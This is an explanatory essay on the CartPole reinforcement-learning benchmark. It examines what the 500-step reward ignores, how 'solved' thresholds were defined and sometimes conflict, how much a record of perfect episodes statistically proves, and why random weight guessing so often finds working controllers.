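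In CartPole-v1, the library labels the 500-step limit a truncation and leaves the time out of the observation, as if the task were to balance the pole indefinitely. But it scores the policy as if the task had a ten-second deadline. Falling just before the deadline earns no extra reward, but a policy can reach step 500 in a state from which it can't recover and still get the full score.

### What the reward leaves out

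All policies that survive to step 500 get the same score, though their behaviour can differ a great deal. A policy that keeps the pole within a degree of vertical scores 500, and so does one that swings it 10 degrees to each side once a second. According to the equations of motion, the swinging policy has to move the cart only about 16 cm to either side, and the average force needed never exceeds about 7 of the 10 newtons available. The cart can stay in the middle or hover near one end, and the policy can reverse its push at almost every step or hold each direction for several steps.

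Policies that score 500 in CartPole-v1 can't differ in effort, because each makes exactly 500 pushes of the same strength. In a version with "do nothing" as a third action, one policy could reach the limit with half as many pushes as another, and the standard reward would still score them equally.

When Selfridge and colleagues penalised a learning system only for failure, it kept the pole within one degree of vertical just 22 percent of the time. They then added a penalty for being in that range, a tenth the size of the penalty for failure, and the share dropped to 8 percent. The system had learned to keep the pole up while avoiding the position a person would call balanced.

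The reward also treats all failures alike. An episode that ends on step 150 gives a return of 150 whether the cart left the track or the pole tipped too far. *Search-based* testing, in which a program looks for situations that make a policy fail, needs a stricter definition of failure. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) counts leaving the track as a fault whatever the score, because a real cart could be damaged at the end of its track, but counts a pole tipping too far as normal behaviour.

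Some researchers use other measures to distinguish policies that can all balance the pole, because the number of steps survived doesn't show how quickly or accurately they do it. *NFQ2.0* (2025) compares policies from different stages of training on a swing-up task, where the policy must first bring the pole up and then hold it there. Its measures include the number of steps until the pole stays within a tolerance zone and the angle error that remains afterwards. The policy from training episode 74 reached the zone soonest, after 70.4 steps on average, but others were faster at keeping the pole there. The preferred policy, from episode 134, stabilised the pole fastest and left the smallest error, though one other policy tied with it within the measured variation.

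### Rewards that grade the balancing

A return of 500 is an example of the mesa phenomenon, since all policies that reach it get the same score and the reward can't separate them any further. Selfridge and colleagues wanted to add a series of goals beyond survival. Later researchers have mostly taken the simpler approach of adding one more thing they cared about to the reward.

In *Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025), the reward drops from 1 to 0 whenever the cart is more than 0.1 units from the centre, but the episode continues. The purpose was to keep the cart near the middle, where the standard reward would let it settle anywhere on the track. *Towards self-organized control* (2021) uses a smooth version instead,

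$$r_t = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi x}{2L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the distance from the centre to the edge. The reward is 1 in the middle, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge, with -100 on the final step.

The smooth cosine reward gives the learner more information. If a cart moves from 1.5 to 1.2 units from the centre, the cosine reward increases, while the first reward stays at 0. The first reward replaces one large plateau with two smaller ones. Neither reward depends on the pole's angle, so a wide swing isn't penalized as long as the cart stays in place. The returns also no longer count steps. With the cosine reward, a cart that balances for 500 steps halfway to the edge earns about 250 points before the final step.

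An extra reward can also make failure more likely. When Selfridge and colleagues raised their penalty for a nearly vertical pole, the system spent even less time there, but it failed more often because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was now relatively smaller. Someone who adds a term for tilt or effort has to decide how much more failure to accept in exchange for improving it.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to design the reward. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the task and its goal, which for Cartpole was to keep the pole balanced upright. The model writes several candidate rewards as code, and the system trains a policy with each. The model also writes its own measures of success, and three separately generated evaluators vote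 on the best candidate. The model then writes variations of the winner, and the cycle repeats.

To check the results, Cardenoso and Caarls used a measure the system had not seen, the mean squared angle of the pole. They trained new policies with each final reward and tested each policy in 128 simulations from random starts. The best Cartpole reward from ten complete runs gave better results than the simulator's default reward, but the average run gave worse results than the default. So the method can find a better reward, but someone has to run it several times and have a reliable way to pick the best one.

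Their Cartpole is also a different task from CartPole-v1. It comes from the IsaacLab simulator, runs for 300 steps and lets the policy set a continuous force. The squared angle distinguishes between policies that keep the pole up for the whole episode, but it doesn't account for the cart, so a policy that holds the pole perfectly upright on a slowly drifting cart would get an excellent score.

### What ten seconds shows

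A full Cartpole episode lasts only ten seconds, but it can still be demanding because errors grow quickly. An uncorrected tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every quarter of a second, and ten seconds contain about 40 such periods.

Suppose 500 pushes are chosen in advance and played back without observing the cart or the pole. If two episodes start with slightly different tilts, both poles receive the same pushes, so the difference between them grows almost as if nobody were pushing. By a small-angle calculation with the simulator's update rule, the growing part of that difference multiplies by about $4 \times 10^{16}$ in 500 steps. Both poles can end within 12 degrees of vertical only if their starting tilts agreed to within about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ rad. The starting tilts cover a range of 0.1 rad, so any fixed list of pushes would succeed from roughly two starts in $10^{16}$.

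A policy that read only the first observation would typically lose the pole after about 250 steps, even if it calculated every later push perfectly. This is because the library reports each observation as 32-bit numbers, which can round the starting tilt by up to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ rad, while the simulation calculates with more digits. A consistent 500 is therefore strong evidence of working feedback, in which the policy keeps observing the pole and corrects its errors as they appear.

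This argument depends on the random starts. Pardo and colleagues point out that if a task always begins in the same state and contains no randomness, a policy can succeed by choosing its actions from the time step alone. Selfridge and colleagues began every trial with the pole upright and still and the cart at rest in the middle, so a recorded list of pushes could in principle have met even their 10,000-step requirement. Their system did use feedback, because it chose each push according to the current region.

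The test is much weaker for the cart. An error in the cart's position doesn't grow by itself, and the pole falls in the same way whether the cart is still or moving at a constant speed. A policy can therefore keep the pole upright while the cart slowly drifts. A cart that starts in the middle and drifts at 0.2 units per second has moved 2.0 units by step 500, which is within the limit of 2.4, so the episode still scores 500. If the simulation continued, the cart would leave the track at about step 600.

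The track limits how far the pole can lean on average. A steady lean makes the cart accelerate, and a lean of 0.28 degrees takes it from rest in the middle to the end of the track in ten seconds. A policy can score 500 while swinging the pole 10 degrees each way, but it will fail if it always holds the pole a third of a degree to one side.

The same calculation for other run lengths gives the fastest drift and the largest steady lean that a policy could have without failing. Both columns assume that the cart starts in the middle of the track, and the lean column also assumes that it starts at rest.

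| Steps | Time | Fastest steady drift (units per second) | Largest steady lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 s | 0.60 | 1.8° |
| 500 | 10 s | 0.24 | 0.28° |
| 800 | 16 s | 0.15 | 0.11° |
| 10,000 | 200 s | 0.012 | 0.0007° |
| 15,000 | 300 s | 0.008 | 0.0003° |

The policy can last 500 steps without responding to the cart's position or velocity, provided that its errors to the left and right roughly cancel. It could hardly do so for 10,000 steps, because it would have to keep the average lean much closer to zero. The 200-step limit of CartPole-v0 is even easier to reach, and researchers still use it. *All On-Board* (2026) uses it to show that the learning algorithm and the simulated cart can both run on a single neuromorphic chip, a processor that computes with electrical spikes. A harder control task would have added little to that demonstration.

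### Runs longer than 500 steps

The cart also drifts in practice. In *Emergent Models*, Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) trained a very small controller by evolutionary search and let its episodes run for up to 800 steps. The controller is a row of 19 numbers that repeatedly update one another under a rule with three trained coefficients, and the middle number determines whether to push left or right. Over 1,000 new episodes, its mean return was 734.93 (standard deviation 107).

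Given these two figures, more than 80 percent of the episodes must have lasted at least 500 steps, which would have earned a perfect score in CartPole-v1. But when Bocchese and colleagues looked at individual episodes, the cart eventually drifted off the track in nearly all of them. The controller corrected the pole's angle very well but made little use of the cart's position. This happened even though 70 percent of the training episodes had started with the cart near an end of the track, to teach the controller to deal with the edges.

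Their other controller was built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. It had a limit of 500 steps and averaged about 317 in 20 test episodes. Most of the episodes they inspected also ended with the cart too far from the centre and the pole still within its limit. This drift was fast enough to show up within 500 steps, but the first controller's slower drift would have been much harder to notice with that limit.

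*Energy-Efficient Cryogenic Neuromorphic Network with Superconducting Memristor* (2025) uses a limit of 15,000 steps, or five minutes, instead of 500. Its controller, a simulated network for hardware that works at very low temperatures, lasted an average of 5,965 steps, about two minutes, in 1,000 test episodes from random starts. At that average, at most 40 percent of the episodes can have reached the full five minutes. The average doesn't show how many ended before step 500, so the controller might have scored a consistent 500 on the standard test or fallen well short.

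In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) also changed the length of the run. They trained policies on one version of Cartpole and tested them on another with a longer run and a different pole length. Neural-network policies did well in training but much worse in the test. Policies in the form of small state machines, which switch between a few simple rules, did well in both. Because the run and the pole changed together, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the neural networks' decline.

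A policy trained on short episodes can learn to sustain a movement for thousands of times longer than any episode it has seen. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper policy on episodes of only 200 steps, with the correct target at each time limit, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Hopper is a different task, so this doesn't show how long a Cartpole policy would last.

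None of these studies takes policies that consistently score 500 in CartPole-v1 and changes only the length of the run. The experiment would take little work, because Gymnasium applies the time limit separately from the simulated physics, and a programmer can raise it with one setting, `max_episode_steps`, when creating the environment.

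## What "solved" means and how many perfect episodes it takes

A score of 500 describes a single episode, so calling Cartpole solved requires deciding how many episodes to run, what to calculate from the scores and what result is good enough. The usual rule for CartPole-v0 was an average return of at least 195 over 100 consecutive episodes. CartPole-v1 has a threshold of 475, which people commonly apply to 100 episodes as well. Informally, though, "solved" often means that the policy scores 500 every time, which is harder to achieve and much harder to verify.

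### Where the thresholds came from

The Gym project's wiki on GitHub defined "solving" CartPole-v0 as an average of 195.0 over 100 consecutive trials. *Unentangled quantum reinforcement learning agents in the OpenAI Gym* (2022) lists the same rule for CartPole-v1, with 475.0 in place of 195.0.

The library stores only the number, in a field called `reward_threshold`. The Farama Foundation's *Make and register* describes this field as the threshold for completing the environment. The documentation of MTEnv, another library built on Gym, keeps an older wording and calls it the threshold "before the task is considered solved". Neither description mentions an average or a number of episodes. An episode does not end at 475 points but continues until the policy fails or reaches step 500. A contributor to Data Science Stack Exchange understandably read the threshold as a total that ends the task.

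The threshold was originally a way to measure how long an agent takes to learn. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) distinguished between final performance, the average return once learning is complete, and learning time. They wrote that one simple way to measure learning time is to count the episodes before the average passes a threshold. They called the choice of threshold for each environment "ad-hoc" and gave the example of 90 percent of what a very heavily trained agent can achieve. The Cartpole thresholds are somewhat stricter, at 97.5 percent of the maximum for CartPole-v0 and 95 percent for CartPole-v1.

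The exact number hardly matters for this purpose, as long as it is too high for a learner to reach by luck and low enough for a good learner to reach reliably. It doesn't have to guarantee that the policy never drops the pole.

People set these numbers by hand, so they can get them wrong. GitHub's *Revise the unattainable reward_threshold to an attainable value* records a correction to FrozenLake, another small task in Gym. The old threshold of 0.78 was higher than the best possible policy's average return, so nobody could have solved the task by that definition.

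### Conflicting definitions

The documentation has listed two thresholds for CartPole-v1. The Farama Foundation's pages for Gym and for version 0.26.3 of Gymnasium listed 475. Another edition of the Gymnasium page listed 500 for CartPole-v1 and 200 for CartPole-v0, as did the documentation for version 1.0.0a1, which the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2024) date to 13 February 2024. The current page lists the maximum return and the registered threshold separately, as 500 and 475 for CartPole-v1 and 200 and 195 for CartPole-v0. The earlier threshold of 500 was probably the maximum return, listed as the threshold by mistake.

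An average of 500 requires every episode to be perfect, while an average of 475 allows some episodes to fall short. Anyone who followed the pages that give 500 as the threshold was therefore demanding a consistent 500, perhaps without realising it.

The current documentation still contains both a lenient and a strict definition of "solved." The strict one applies under the optional older reward scheme, which has a threshold of 0. A policy can average 0 only if it never fails. The physics and the time limit are the same under both schemes.

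Papers have defined "solved" in other ways. Knight and Lerner (2018), in *Natural Gradient Deep Q-learning*, give the CartPole-v1 threshold as 450 "over the course of 100 timesteps". They presumably meant 100 episodes, since 100 time steps can't earn more than 100 points. The mistake didn't affect their results, which they scored differently. *Solving the scalarization issues of Advantage-based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) defines solving as a cumulative reward of 195 and doesn't mention an average, so one episode of 195 steps would be enough if the definition is read literally.

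*Balancing a CartPole System with Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, 2020), a tutorial, gives the usual definition of "solved" for CartPole-v0 in its text and uses two different stopping rules in its code. The program that trains a neural network stops when the recent average reaches the episode limit minus five, which is 195 in CartPole-v0 and would be 495 in CartPole-v1. The program that fills in a table of values doesn't use an average. It stops after more than 120 consecutive episodes of at least 199 steps each, and a single early fall resets the count.

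*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) requires a policy to reach a target average over 100 consecutive episodes and fail in fewer than five of them. Its version of Cartpole has additional zones that add or subtract points. Without the zones, the target would be 450, and any policy that met the failure limit would also meet the target, because even four immediate falls and 96 episodes of 500 steps average about 480.

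Bocchese and colleagues call the task solved when an agent consistently reaches a return of about 500, which is close to the informal definition. Readers can check such a claim only if they know how many episodes "consistently" covers.

### What an average of 475 allows

Suppose a policy scores 500 in 95 episodes and drops the pole after ten steps in the other five. Its average is

$$\frac{95 \times 500 + 5 \times 10}{100} = 475.5,$$

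so it has solved CartPole-v1. By the registered threshold, a policy can solve the task and still fail within 0.2 seconds one time in twenty.

If the failures come later, the threshold allows more of them. Let $f$ be the share of episodes that fail and $L$ their average length. The overall average is $500 - f(500 - L)$, which is at least 475 when

$$f \le \frac{25}{500 - L}.$$

| Average length of the failed episodes | Largest share that can fail |
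|---|---|
| 10 steps | 5.1% |
| 100 steps | 6.3% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 400 steps | 25% |
| 475 steps | 100% |

In the last row, the policy has never once kept the pole up until the time limit.

CartPole-v0 has shorter episodes than CartPole-v1, but its threshold allows fewer immediate falls. With 98 perfect episodes and two that end after ten steps, the average is 196.2, which passes. If a third episode ends that early, the average drops to 194.3, which fails. In CartPole-v1, a policy can have five such episodes out of 100 and still pass. The longer episodes therefore made the task harder for a policy whose cart drifts slowly, but made "solved" easier to reach for one that occasionally fails at the start.

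Real policies do fail this way. In *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning*, Kurniawan, Vamplew and colleagues (2020) trained policies in Gym's two-action Cartpole but raised the time limit to 100,000 steps, or about 33 minutes. They tested every finished policy from 100 random starts and reported its average return and number of full-length episodes. One policy averaged 96,004.04 steps, with 96 full-length episodes, so the other four lasted 404 steps in total, or about 101 each. With a limit of 500 steps, the same episodes would have averaged 484, and the policy would have passed the threshold despite dropping the pole after about two seconds in one episode out of 25.

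Another of their policies failed in 17 of its 100 episodes, after 380 steps on average. The published figures don't show how much the lengths of those 17 episodes varied. If none exceeded 500 steps, the average over all 100 episodes, capped at 500 steps each, would have been 479.6, and this policy would have passed too.

### One long trial or many short ones

In 1985, Selfridge and colleagues used a criterion of a single trial of 10,000 steps (about 3.3 minutes) without failure, with no average or threshold. They measured how efficiently the system learned by counting the failures before that trial. Like Gym's threshold, their criterion marked the end of learning, and they didn't use it to estimate how often the finished policy would fail.

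A trial that long can reveal a slow drift that a 500-step episode would miss. But all of the trials began from the same state, so repeating one with a fixed, deterministic policy would reveal nothing new. CartPole-v1 starts each episode from a random state, so 100 perfect episodes show that the policy can balance the pole from 100 different starts.

The policy with four early falls shows why varied starts matter. Those four episodes lasted 404 steps in total, so all the failures came before step 500, and every other episode reached step 100,000. A single long trial from a random start would have had about a 96 percent chance of missing the problem. Other policies failed later. One of Kurniawan and colleagues' table-based policies averaged 2,177 steps but never reached 100,000 in 100 attempts. With an average that high, many of its steps came after CartPole-v1 would have ended the episode,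 so a 500-step test could have missed some or all of its failures.

### Which policy the score describes

An average of 475 over 100 episodes can come from a policy that is still learning, from the best stretch of a long training run, or from a new test of a finished policy. These results can look the same in a table, but only a new test measures how well a particular policy performs.

During training, the policy usually changes between episodes and often within them. An average over the last 100 episodes therefore mixes the results of many policies, and the current policy may be better or worse than most of them. Kumar's neural-network program uses such an average to decide when to stop training, and the average may cover fewer than 100 episodes because the code includes whatever scores exist so far.

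Many learners also choose some pushes at random to discover better ones, which researchers call exploration. In Kumar's table-based program, the share of random choices never drops below 10 percent. With two actions, a random choice matches the policy's choice half the time, so even at that minimum about 5 percent of pushes go against the policy's choice, or about ten in a 200-step episode. These pushes might cause a policy to fail, and even a policy that completes its episodes might do better without them.

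Knight and Lerner instead scored each training run by its best 100-episode average, which they described as the Gym standard. This favours lucky stretches. Suppose a policy doesn't change at all and drops the pole after ten steps in 8 percent of its episodes. It averages about 461, and its chance of passing the 475 threshold in one test of 100 episodes is about 18 percent. Knight and Lerner's Cartpole runs had 2,000 episodes, which is enough for 20 separate blocks of 100. The chance that at least one block passes is

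$$1 - (1 - 0.18)^{20} \approx 98\%,$$

and stretches that overlap two blocks provide still more opportunities. The same policy would nearly always count as solved by its best stretch, and usually not by a single test.

Using the best stretch to compare two learning algorithms is less of a problem, because luck helps both equally if their runs are equally long. Knight and Lerner also ran their chosen settings ten more times, so that the comparison didn't rest on the runs that had led them to choose those settings. But their figure still describes a stretch of training, and there may be no single policy that would achieve it again.

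To avoid these problems, a tester can stop the learning, turn off exploration and run new episodes. In *On Reinforcement Learning of Control Actions in Noisy and Non-Markovian Domains*, Pendrith did this for five learning algorithms on a simulated cart and pole. After the first trial in which the system balanced the pole for the required number of steps, Pendrith fixed the policy and gave it further trials of the same length from random starts. The number of trials before the first success measured how fast the algorithm learned, and the number of later successes measured how good the resulting policy was.

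*Evolving Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning by means of UMDAc* (2019) shows why it is worth testing a selected policy again. The study compared two evolutionary methods on CartPole-v0 and tested the best policy from each of ten runs another 100 times. Policies from one method scored 200 almost every time, but some scores from the other, a genetic algorithm, fell below 100. The paper attributes this to poorer generalisation. Luck during selection could also have contributed, since easy starting positions can make a policy look better than it is.

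### How much a perfect record proves

A consistent 500 avoids the problem with averages, because a single failure breaks it. A perfect record puts a likely upper limit on how often the policy fails, but it doesn't show that the policy never fails.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy fails before step 500 in a random episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ perfect episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A policy with a large $p$ would rarely achieve this. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance:

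$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3.

| Perfect episodes, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

After 100 perfect episodes, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 3 percent, in the sense that a policy with a higher rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty. Getting the bound below one failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 perfect episodes. That is about 1.5 million steps, or more than eight hours of simulated balancing, though a computer can run it far faster.

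The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may well be zero. It also doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3 percent, because that chance depends on what the tester believed before the test. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, the result is close to the bound. After 100 perfect episodes, there would be a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 2.9 percent, and the next episode would have a 1 in 102 chance of failing.

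One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate considerably. The bound is about 4.7 percent for a policy with 99 perfect episodes out of 100, and about 9 percent for one with 96. A tester who sees a failure also can't report only the perfect streak that follows, because the earlier episodes came from the same policy.

Published results are often based on much smaller tests. On Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models, a results file by pyflynn (2023), *CartPole-v1*, reports a mean of 500.0 over ten episodes. All ten must have been perfect, but the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26 percent. A policy that fails in one episode out of ten would produce the same result 35 percent of the time. Another file, by Bly (2023), *CartPole-v1*, reports a mean of 485.2 over ten episodes. This is above the threshold of 475, but at least one episode must have failed. A file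 from September 2025 (Hugging Face, 2025) still used ten episodes, for a policy with a mean of 214.

### What the calculation assumes

The policy has to stay the same throughout the test. If it keeps learning, each episode tests a slightly different policy, and the record doesn't give a failure rate for any of them. Some policies calculate a probability for each push and choose at random according to those probabilities. Always taking the more probable push makes this a different policy, so a tester should use the version the claim is about.

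The starts have to be independent draws from the same distribution. Gymnasium lets a tester call `reset` with a seed, a number that determines the random start. Setting a seed once before the test is harmless because the later starts will still differ, but using the same seed before every episode makes all the starts identical. If the policy has no randomness, 100 perfect scores are then no more evidence than one.

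If a policy has no randomness, the four starting values determine whether an episode is perfect or a failure. These values form a point in a four-dimensional box, and the failure rate is the share of the box's volume from which the policy fails.

A small share of the volume can still cover a wide range of each variable. Suppose a policy fails whenever all four starting values are in the top 40 percent of their ranges. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination occurs with probability $0.4^4$, or 2.6 percent, so the policy would pass a test of 100 episodes about 7 percent of the time. The bound also applies only to starts from the standard distribution and to the one policy tested. The same algorithm may produce a much worse policy in another training run.

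### Picking the best of several policies

The calculation also assumes that the tester didn't choose the policy because of its result. People often save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training, test them all and report the best. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend something similar, because their policies sometimes got worse with further training. For a run of 20,000 episodes, they suggest comparing all the policies from the last 500 or so.

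This is a sensible way to find a good policy, but the winning score will tend to be too high. Take a policy that fails in 2 percent of its episodes. Its chance of 100 perfect episodes is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%.$$

Now suppose that training produces 20 checkpoints, all with this same failure rate, and that the tester gives each one its own 100 random starts. The chance that at least one of them achieves a perfect record is

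$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{20} \approx 94\%.$$

The tester will almost certainly find a policy with a "consistent 500", but it will be no better than the other 19. In another 100 episodes, it would again have only a 13 percent chance of a perfect record.

With more candidates, even worse policies can pass. A policy that fails in one episode out of 20 has only a 0.6 percent chance of succeeding in all 100 episodes of a test. Among 500 such policies, again tested independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 percent.

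Short tests make the problem worse. The sample code in the Data Science Stack Exchange post, which the contributor attributes to the Gym website, makes a random change to a model, runs five episodes and reports success if their average reaches the threshold, then tries another change. In either version of the task, one immediate fall in five episodes brings the average below the threshold. But a policy that falls immediately in a quarter of its episodes has a 24 percent chance of completing five without a fall, so the program would need to try only about four such policies, on average, to report a success.

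The figures for 20 and 500 candidates assume independent tests. If the checkpoints all fail from the same starts and the tester gives them the same 100 starts, they will all pass or all fail together, and the chance that at least one passes is the same as for a single policy. Kurniawan and colleagues used the same starts for all the methods within each trial, which makes the comparison fairer because no method gets an easier set. The winner's score may still be higher than it would be on other starts, because a method may suit those particular starts by chance.

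Selection can also happen without checkpoints, when someone adjusts a learning algorithm's settings until the test score looks good. Brockman and colleagues raised this risk in 2016. Contests in other kinds of machine learning can hide the test answers from participants, but Gym had no hidden test set. Brockman and colleagues asked people to publish their code and describe their parameters so that others could judge whether an algorithm was fitted too closely to the task.

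A tester can allow for the selection in the calculation. With 20 checkpoints, it is enough to divide the 5 percent by 20 and use 0.25 percent instead, and this works even if the tests aren't independent. The bound after 100 perfect episodes then rises from 3.0 to

$$1 - 0.0025^{1/100} \approx 5.8\%.$$

Because 0.0025 is the square of 0.05, restoring the original bound takes exactly twice as many episodes, or 200 per checkpoint and 4,000 in total.

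Retesting only the winner takes fewer episodes. The tester can use 100 episodes per checkpoint to choose a policy, then run 100 new ones with that policy, for a total of 2,100. If all the new episodes are perfect, the ordinary bound of 3 percent applies, because the earlier results played no part in the second test. But the tester has to accept the outcome, because moving on to the runner-up if the winner fails, and then to the next, turns the new test into another round of selection.

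## How easy the task is, and what a solved score says about the learner

A perfect record in new test episodes is good evidence that a policy balances the pole. Papers and tutorials often use the same record to argue that the learning method works. That claim needs more evidence, because a policy that balances the pole is easy to find.

Researchers have known for decades that good Cartpole controllers are easy to find. Geva and Sitte (1993), in *A cartpole experiment benchmark for trainable controllers*, searched at random for the weights of a controller and quickly found some that worked from a wide range of starting states. They concluded that finding a satisfactory controller does not prove that a training method is effective. They also reviewed the published methods that learned without a teacher. The results were hard to compare, and for most of the methods there was no clear evidence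 that they beat random search.

### Guessing the weights

The simplest controllers of this kind are linear rules. A linear rule multiplies each of the four variables by a fixed weight, adds up the results and looks only at the sign:

$$\text{push right if } k_1 x + k_2\dot x + k_3\theta + k_4\dot\theta > 0, \text{ and left otherwise.}$$

The policy consists of four weights. Random search draws values for them, runs the policy, and draws new values if the pole falls. A failure shows only that those values didn't work.

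The blog post *Simple reinforcement learning methods to learn CartPole* describes a random search in Gym that drew weights between -1 and 1, tried each set for one episode, and stopped when an episode lasted 200 steps. Over 1,000 repetitions, the search took 13.53 episodes on average, which implies that about 7.4 percent of the sets reached the 200-step limit.

One episode is a weak test. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) used a stricter one, running each network for 20 episodes of CartPole-v0. The study tested 10,000 untrained neural networks of each of three designs, with every weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest design had no hidden layer, so it calculated one weighted sum for each action and chose the action with the larger sum. The other designs had one or two hidden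 layers of four units each. Over 3 percent of the simplest networks averaged more than 195, the reward threshold.

At a pass rate of 3 percent, a search would have to try about 33 networks on average to find one that passes, and 100 networks would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. All 200,000 episodes for the simplest design took 190 seconds on a 32-core computer, so the search found a passing network roughly every 0.6 seconds.

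The blog's search succeeded more often partly because its standard for success was easier to meet. If both percentages applied to the same set of rules, only about 40 percent of the rules the search accepted would average 195 over 20 episodes.

Random pushes don't explain these successes. In *The Difficulty of Cartpole*, another blog post, the best of 2,000 episodes with actions chosen by coin flip lasted 104 steps, and most lasted between 10 and 30. But 50 out of 2,000 small untrained networks completed a 200-step episode. An untrained network's pushes depend on the state of the pole, and some networks happen to push in the right direction.

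Oller and colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by guessing network weights at random, because this doesn't depend on any learning algorithm or its settings. They looked at the whole distribution of the networks' scores. Higher scores were progressively rarer from 10 to 190 points, but the count rose sharply in the last group, which covered scores of 195 to 200. The time limit contributes to this peak by giving the same score to every network that lasts until then.

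They also sorted the networks by average score and found a smooth curve, which they took as a sign that many algorithms could improve step by step with little risk of getting stuck. That seems too optimistic, because the curve shows only that networks with every intermediate score exist, not that a small change in the weights leads from one to the next. The first blog post also tried hill climbing, which makes small random changes to a rule and keeps those that improve the score. More than half of the runs got stuck at initial weights where no small change helped.

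Scores varied little between episodes for the worst and best networks, but a great deal for those in between. Many networks with a low average still completed some episodes from favourable starts. A learning algorithm can use these successes, but they make progress hard to measure because a better score may only reflect an easier start.

Oller and colleagues called Cartpole trivial and "probably not a suitable benchmark for testing sophisticated RL algorithms". They ran the same guessing procedure on the other classic control tasks in Gym, and it didn't work on all of them. The table gives the best average score among 10,000 networks, and higher is better in every row.

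| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best network, no hidden layer | Best network, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Acrobot | -60 | -75.6 | -76.0 |
| Pendulum | -140 | -811.6 | -635.3 |
| MountainCar | -110 | -120.2 | -123.3 |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 90 | 0.0 | 96.1 |

In the other four tasks, the program starts some distance from its goal and has to reach it by swinging up a pendulum or driving a car out of a valley. A Cartpole episode begins with the pole almost upright, so the program starts at the goal and only has to stay there. *NFQ2.0* also distinguishes balancing from swing-up. Data from purely random actions can be enough to learn balancing, but such actions would rarely, if ever, bring a hanging pole upright.

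### Why so many weightings work

The linear rule uses only the sign of the weighted sum, so multiplying all four weights by the same positive number doesn't change its behaviour, which depends on three ratios between the weights. These ratios don't have to be precise, because the push is much stronger than gravity near vertical and a small tilt grows by only about 8 percent per step. If the rule pushes the wrong way once, it can usually correct the mistake over the next few steps.

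All four weights should be positive. A pole that leans or swings to the right needs a push to the right. A cart that is too far right also needs a push to the right, which looks backwards, because it has to move further right to tip the pole left before it can come back.

With weights of 1, 2, 20 and 4, and the cart at rest one unit to the right of centre with the pole upright and still, the sum is 1, so the rule pushes right. The push leaves the cart moving right at 0.20 units per second and the pole swinging left at 0.29 rad/s. The sum falls to 0.22, so the rule pushes right again. After the second push the sum is -0.67, so the rule pushes left. By then the pole is leaning left, and the pushes that keep it from falling carry the cart back towards the centre.

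Random weights are all positive one time in 16, but this isn't quite enough. A small-angle calculation gives the remaining conditions if we assume that the rule can switch direction instantly. Its pushes then hold the weighted sum close to zero. Combining this with the equation for the pole's rotation gives

$$\left(k_4 - \tfrac{2}{3}k_2\right)s^3 + \left(k_3 - \tfrac{2}{3}k_1\right)s^2 + g k_2\, s + g k_1 = 0,$$

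where the solutions $s$ are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink. When the push can bring the sum to zero, every disturbance dies out if

$$k_1 > 0, \qquad k_2 > 0, \qquad k_4 > \tfrac{2}{3}k_2, \qquad \frac{k_3}{k_4} > \frac{k_1}{k_2}.$$

The condition $k_4 > \tfrac{2}{3}k_2$ ensures a push to the right lowers the sum. If the cart's velocity had too much weight, each push to the right would raise the sum and lead to another. The condition on the ratios keeps the cart from overshooting the centre by more each time.

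By calculation, about 1.2 percent of rules with normally distributed weights meet all four conditions. This figure applies to Oller and colleagues' simplest networks because choosing the larger of two weighted sums is the same as taking the sign of their difference. But over 3 percent of those networks passed the threshold, so more than half of those that passed probably violate at least one condition and passed because 200 steps were too few for the problem to show.

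A small negative $k_1$, for instance, makes the rule drive the cart away from the centre. With $k_1 = -0.2$, $k_2 = 1$ and the other weights suitably positive, this outward movement takes at least 3.5 seconds to double, and a full CartPole-v0 episode lasts only four seconds. More of these rules would fail on CartPole-v1, although some would still last 500 steps. But even if only 1 percent of random rules passed the longer test, a search would need about 100 guesses on average, which is very little computation.

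Brownlee reports that Geva and Sitte noted that the linear rule, which works from the centre of the track, fails when the cart is far enough from the middle. The position term can then make the rule tip the pole too far or push the cart off the end. Geva and Sitte used their analysis of the rule to turn Cartpole into a stricter test.

### Solved after zero episodes

A person who understands the physics can write a working rule without any search. OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page that anyone could edit, listed how many episodes each submission needed before solving a task. For MountainCar, Zhiqing Xiao's entry is 0, with the note "use close-form preset policy", meaning a formula written in advance. Xiao also has zero-episode entries for the continuous version of MountainCar and for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. Other MountainCar entries range from 10 episodes to 1,967.

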